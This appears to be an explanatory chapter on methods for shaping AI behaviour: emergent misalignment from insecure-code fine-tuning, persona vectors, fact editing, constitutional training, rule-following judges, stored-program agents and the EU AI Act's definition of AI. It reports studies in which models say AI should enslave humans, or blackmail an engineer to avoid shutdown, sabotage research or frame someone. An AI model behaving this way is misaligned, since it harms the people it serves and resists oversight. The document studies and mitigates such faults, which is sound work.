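In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

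In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it hardly ever gave misaligned answers. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change. The model had apparently learned something from the assistant deceiving the user in the original examples.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes this to the characters, or personas, that a model learns from its training text. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity they called a "misaligned persona". It was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters, and it grew stronger in models trained on bad answers. Artificially increasing it made a model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training the misaligned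 model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to return it to normal.

A persona explains how a narrow change could spread, but not why gradient descent doesn't just teach the model to write bad code and leave its other behaviour unchanged. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this in models trained to give bad medical advice. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing answers on other subjects. The confined solution needed larger weight changes to fit the data equally well, and it drifted towards general misbehaviour once they removed the penalty. A preference for smaller weights led the modular addition network to a correct general rule, but here it favoured a harmful one.

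### Changing the model's internals

If researchers can find the pattern behind a fault, they can try to change it without more training examples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) does this for traits such as flattery and making up facts. The method takes a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait and subtracts its average activity when it doesn't, which gives a direction that represents the trait. Subtracting this direction while the model answers suppressed the trait but also made the models less capable in general. Adding the direction during training had fewer side effects. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the training data pushes the weights towards it less, and the developers remove the direction after training.

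Researchers can also change individual facts. A layer of a language model turns an incoming list of numbers *k*, which might represent "the Eiffel Tower", into an output *Wk* that carries facts such as its location. To make the output *v* instead, it is enough to replace the matrix *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

For the input *k*, the added term changes the output by exactly *v* − *Wk*. For another input *k*′, it changes the output by the same amount multiplied by (*k* · *k*′)/(*k* · *k*), which is zero if the two inputs are orthogonal. If *k* is (1, 0) and *k*′ is (0.8, 0.6), the output for the second fact changes by 80% of the amount intended for the first.

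Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), used a version of this formula that protects inputs common in ordinary text. When they edited a fact in GPT-2 and then reworded the question, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 96% of cases. But Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing a fact often left its consequences unchanged. For example, a model edited to add a son to a family should also say that his sisters have a new brother, but edited models often failed such tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Language models that write weights directly don't yet solve this problem, because they have so far worked mostly on small networks.

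### Teaching a model written principles

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions come first. Developers use such a document partly as a specification. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failure to follow the Model Spec's principles among the faults OpenAI tests for. In training, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a constitution is an input that helps generate data, not a statement of the model's final behaviour.

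In Anthropic's original method, which it presented in 2022, this worked as follows:

1. The model answers a difficult request.
2. Software picks one of the principles, and the model criticises its answer by that principle and rewrites it.
3. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model compares pairs of new answers by a principle, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of answer it prefers more probable.

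If a programmer changes "multiple of 10" to "multiple of 9" in a Luhn program, the program applies the new rule to the next number it checks. Changing a sentence in a constitution has no effect on a trained model until its developers generate new data and retrain it, and even then they have to test what it learned.

Newer methods teach the document more directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, after pretraining but before it learns from examples of good behaviour. Two models that learn from the same examples can then end up with different values, depending on which specification they read about. Suppose both learn to recommend the cheaper of two laptops, but one has read that it does this to save people money and the other that it does this to avoid waste. The examples don't cover a cheap laptop that will break within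 a year, so the models may disagree about it because of what they read.

A model may also apply a rule inconsistently even when the rule is in its prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using models that judge whether an answer breaks a rule. In one answer, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule about regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole Model Spec, which contains the rule. All the models tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. In an ordinary program, adding unrelated checks doesn't change the result of an existing one. Further training and clearer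 rules made the judges more consistent, but asking them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

Some of the trouble comes from the specifications that AI companies write for their models. Anthropic also lists a study that found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in them. When two principles conflict and the text does not rank them, the training data determine which one the system follows, perhaps without anyone noticing.

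### Whether the lessons carry over

If a model has learned a principle, it should follow it in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved:

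| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right action in nearly the same situation as the test had little effect. Examples that also explained the action worked much better. The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, resemble the test far less, but they worked as well as the explained examples with a twenty-eighth of the text. They also gave the best overall result in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost stopped blackmailing anyone.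 It still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so training on situations close to a test can hide a fault without fixing it.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

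It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also found that models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own, which suggests that a model can know the constitution without fully adopting it.

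Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He now wants his team to focus on problems such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

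All ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress at every step. Lindsey writes about a model's character as a whole, for which no complete test exists. Both findings can hold if developers can reliably train away faults they can measure but can't count on a general principle to prevent faults they haven't thought of. The results on advice and stories are the best evidence that a principle can sometimes prevent such faults, though they come from older models and a limited set of tests.

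### Putting rules in code around the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and move part of its work into ordinary code. In Qi and colleagues' system, a language model writes a Python program for a type of task and marks which values can vary. For the question about 1995, these would be the year and the number of years. When a similar task arrives, the system runs the program with the new values, and the language model revises the program only if this run fails. If a step is hard to write as explicit rules, such as judging whether an article is relevant, the program can call a model for that step.

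Before storing a program, the system tries it on variants of the task, and rejects it if its output doesn't change as it should. Qi and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but decided every step afresh. These are some of the success rates:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Stored programs |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with varying names and numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% |
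| Telecom customer service, all of four attempts | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Airline customer service, all of four attempts | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| One-off tasks in office software | 84.9% | 62.4% |

The approach suits tasks that recur. On the mathematics problems it cost a seventh as much as the ordinary agent, because 93% of them needed no new program. On the one-off tasks it cost more than twice as much, because the system wrote a new program for each task and never reused it. Many of its failures on these tasks came from programs that ended on the wrong web page, for example by stopping before an order's confirmation page.

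Stored code also makes improvements more likely to last. When the language model revises a program, the new version must still solve the earlier tasks. On the mathematics problems, a stored program solved an earlier problem of the same type in 96% of cases, compared with 83% for programs written separately for each problem. Experience helped less when it was stored only as text. On the telecom tasks, giving the ordinary agent records of past attempts raised its success rate on single attempts from 60% to 67%, while the system with stored programs reached 79%.

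However, a program repeats its mistakes as reliably as its successes. When Qi and colleagues switched off the test on variants, one program ignored its input and filled in database records with wrong values. They recommend that people review stored programs before using them for anything important. People can do this because the rules are readable, but the review doesn't cover the answers of any model the program calls.

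### Rules written by people in EU law

The distinction between written and learned systems has legal consequences in the European Union. Under Article 3 of the AI Act (2024), an AI system is a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It lists machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge as techniques that make inference possible.

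The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which do not bind courts, include some systems written by people and exclude others. An old expert system for medical diagnosis counts as AI because it draws conclusions from its knowledge, even though that knowledge came from doctors. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a written formula does not count. Under the guidelines, inference can take place while developers are building a system, so a model with fixed weights still qualifies. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone duties for high-risk systems but would not change the definition.

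Neither text was written with coding agents in mind. Applying the recital to systems whose origin and form don't match gives mixed results:

| System | Source of the rules | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Network with hand-set weights that finds the larger of two numbers | A person | Not AI |
| Luhn network written by a Claude model | A person stated the rule, and the model chose the weights | Probably not AI |
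| Breakout program written by Codex | A coding agent, guided by game scores | Unclear |
| Small decision tree fitted to loan data | A learning algorithm | AI |

The network with hand-set weights shows that being a neural network is not enough. The decision tree shows that readable rules are no exemption.

The Breakout program is harder to classify. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't apply, because no natural person defined the program's rules. That reading would also deny the exclusion to a payroll program that a coding agent wrote from the tax tables, which can hardly be its purpose. A program outside the exclusion must still meet the definition in Article 3 to count as an AI system. The Breakout program arguably does, because Codex worked out from scores how to reach an objective. But if Jiayi Weng had written the same file by hand, it would resemble the excluded chess program, and an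 inspector who had only the file could not tell whether Weng or Codex had written it.

Whether a program counts as AI matters more for lending than for playing Breakout, because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppose a bank has a coding agent turn its written lending policy into Python. People defined those rules and the agent only translated them, so the bank has a good case that the program is not AI. If the bank instead gives the agent a table of past loans and asks for rules that predict defaults, the agent is acting as a learning algorithm, and the program should count as AI even if it is just as short and readable. A regulator would need to know what the bank gave the agent, as well as what the agent wrote, to tell the two programs apart.
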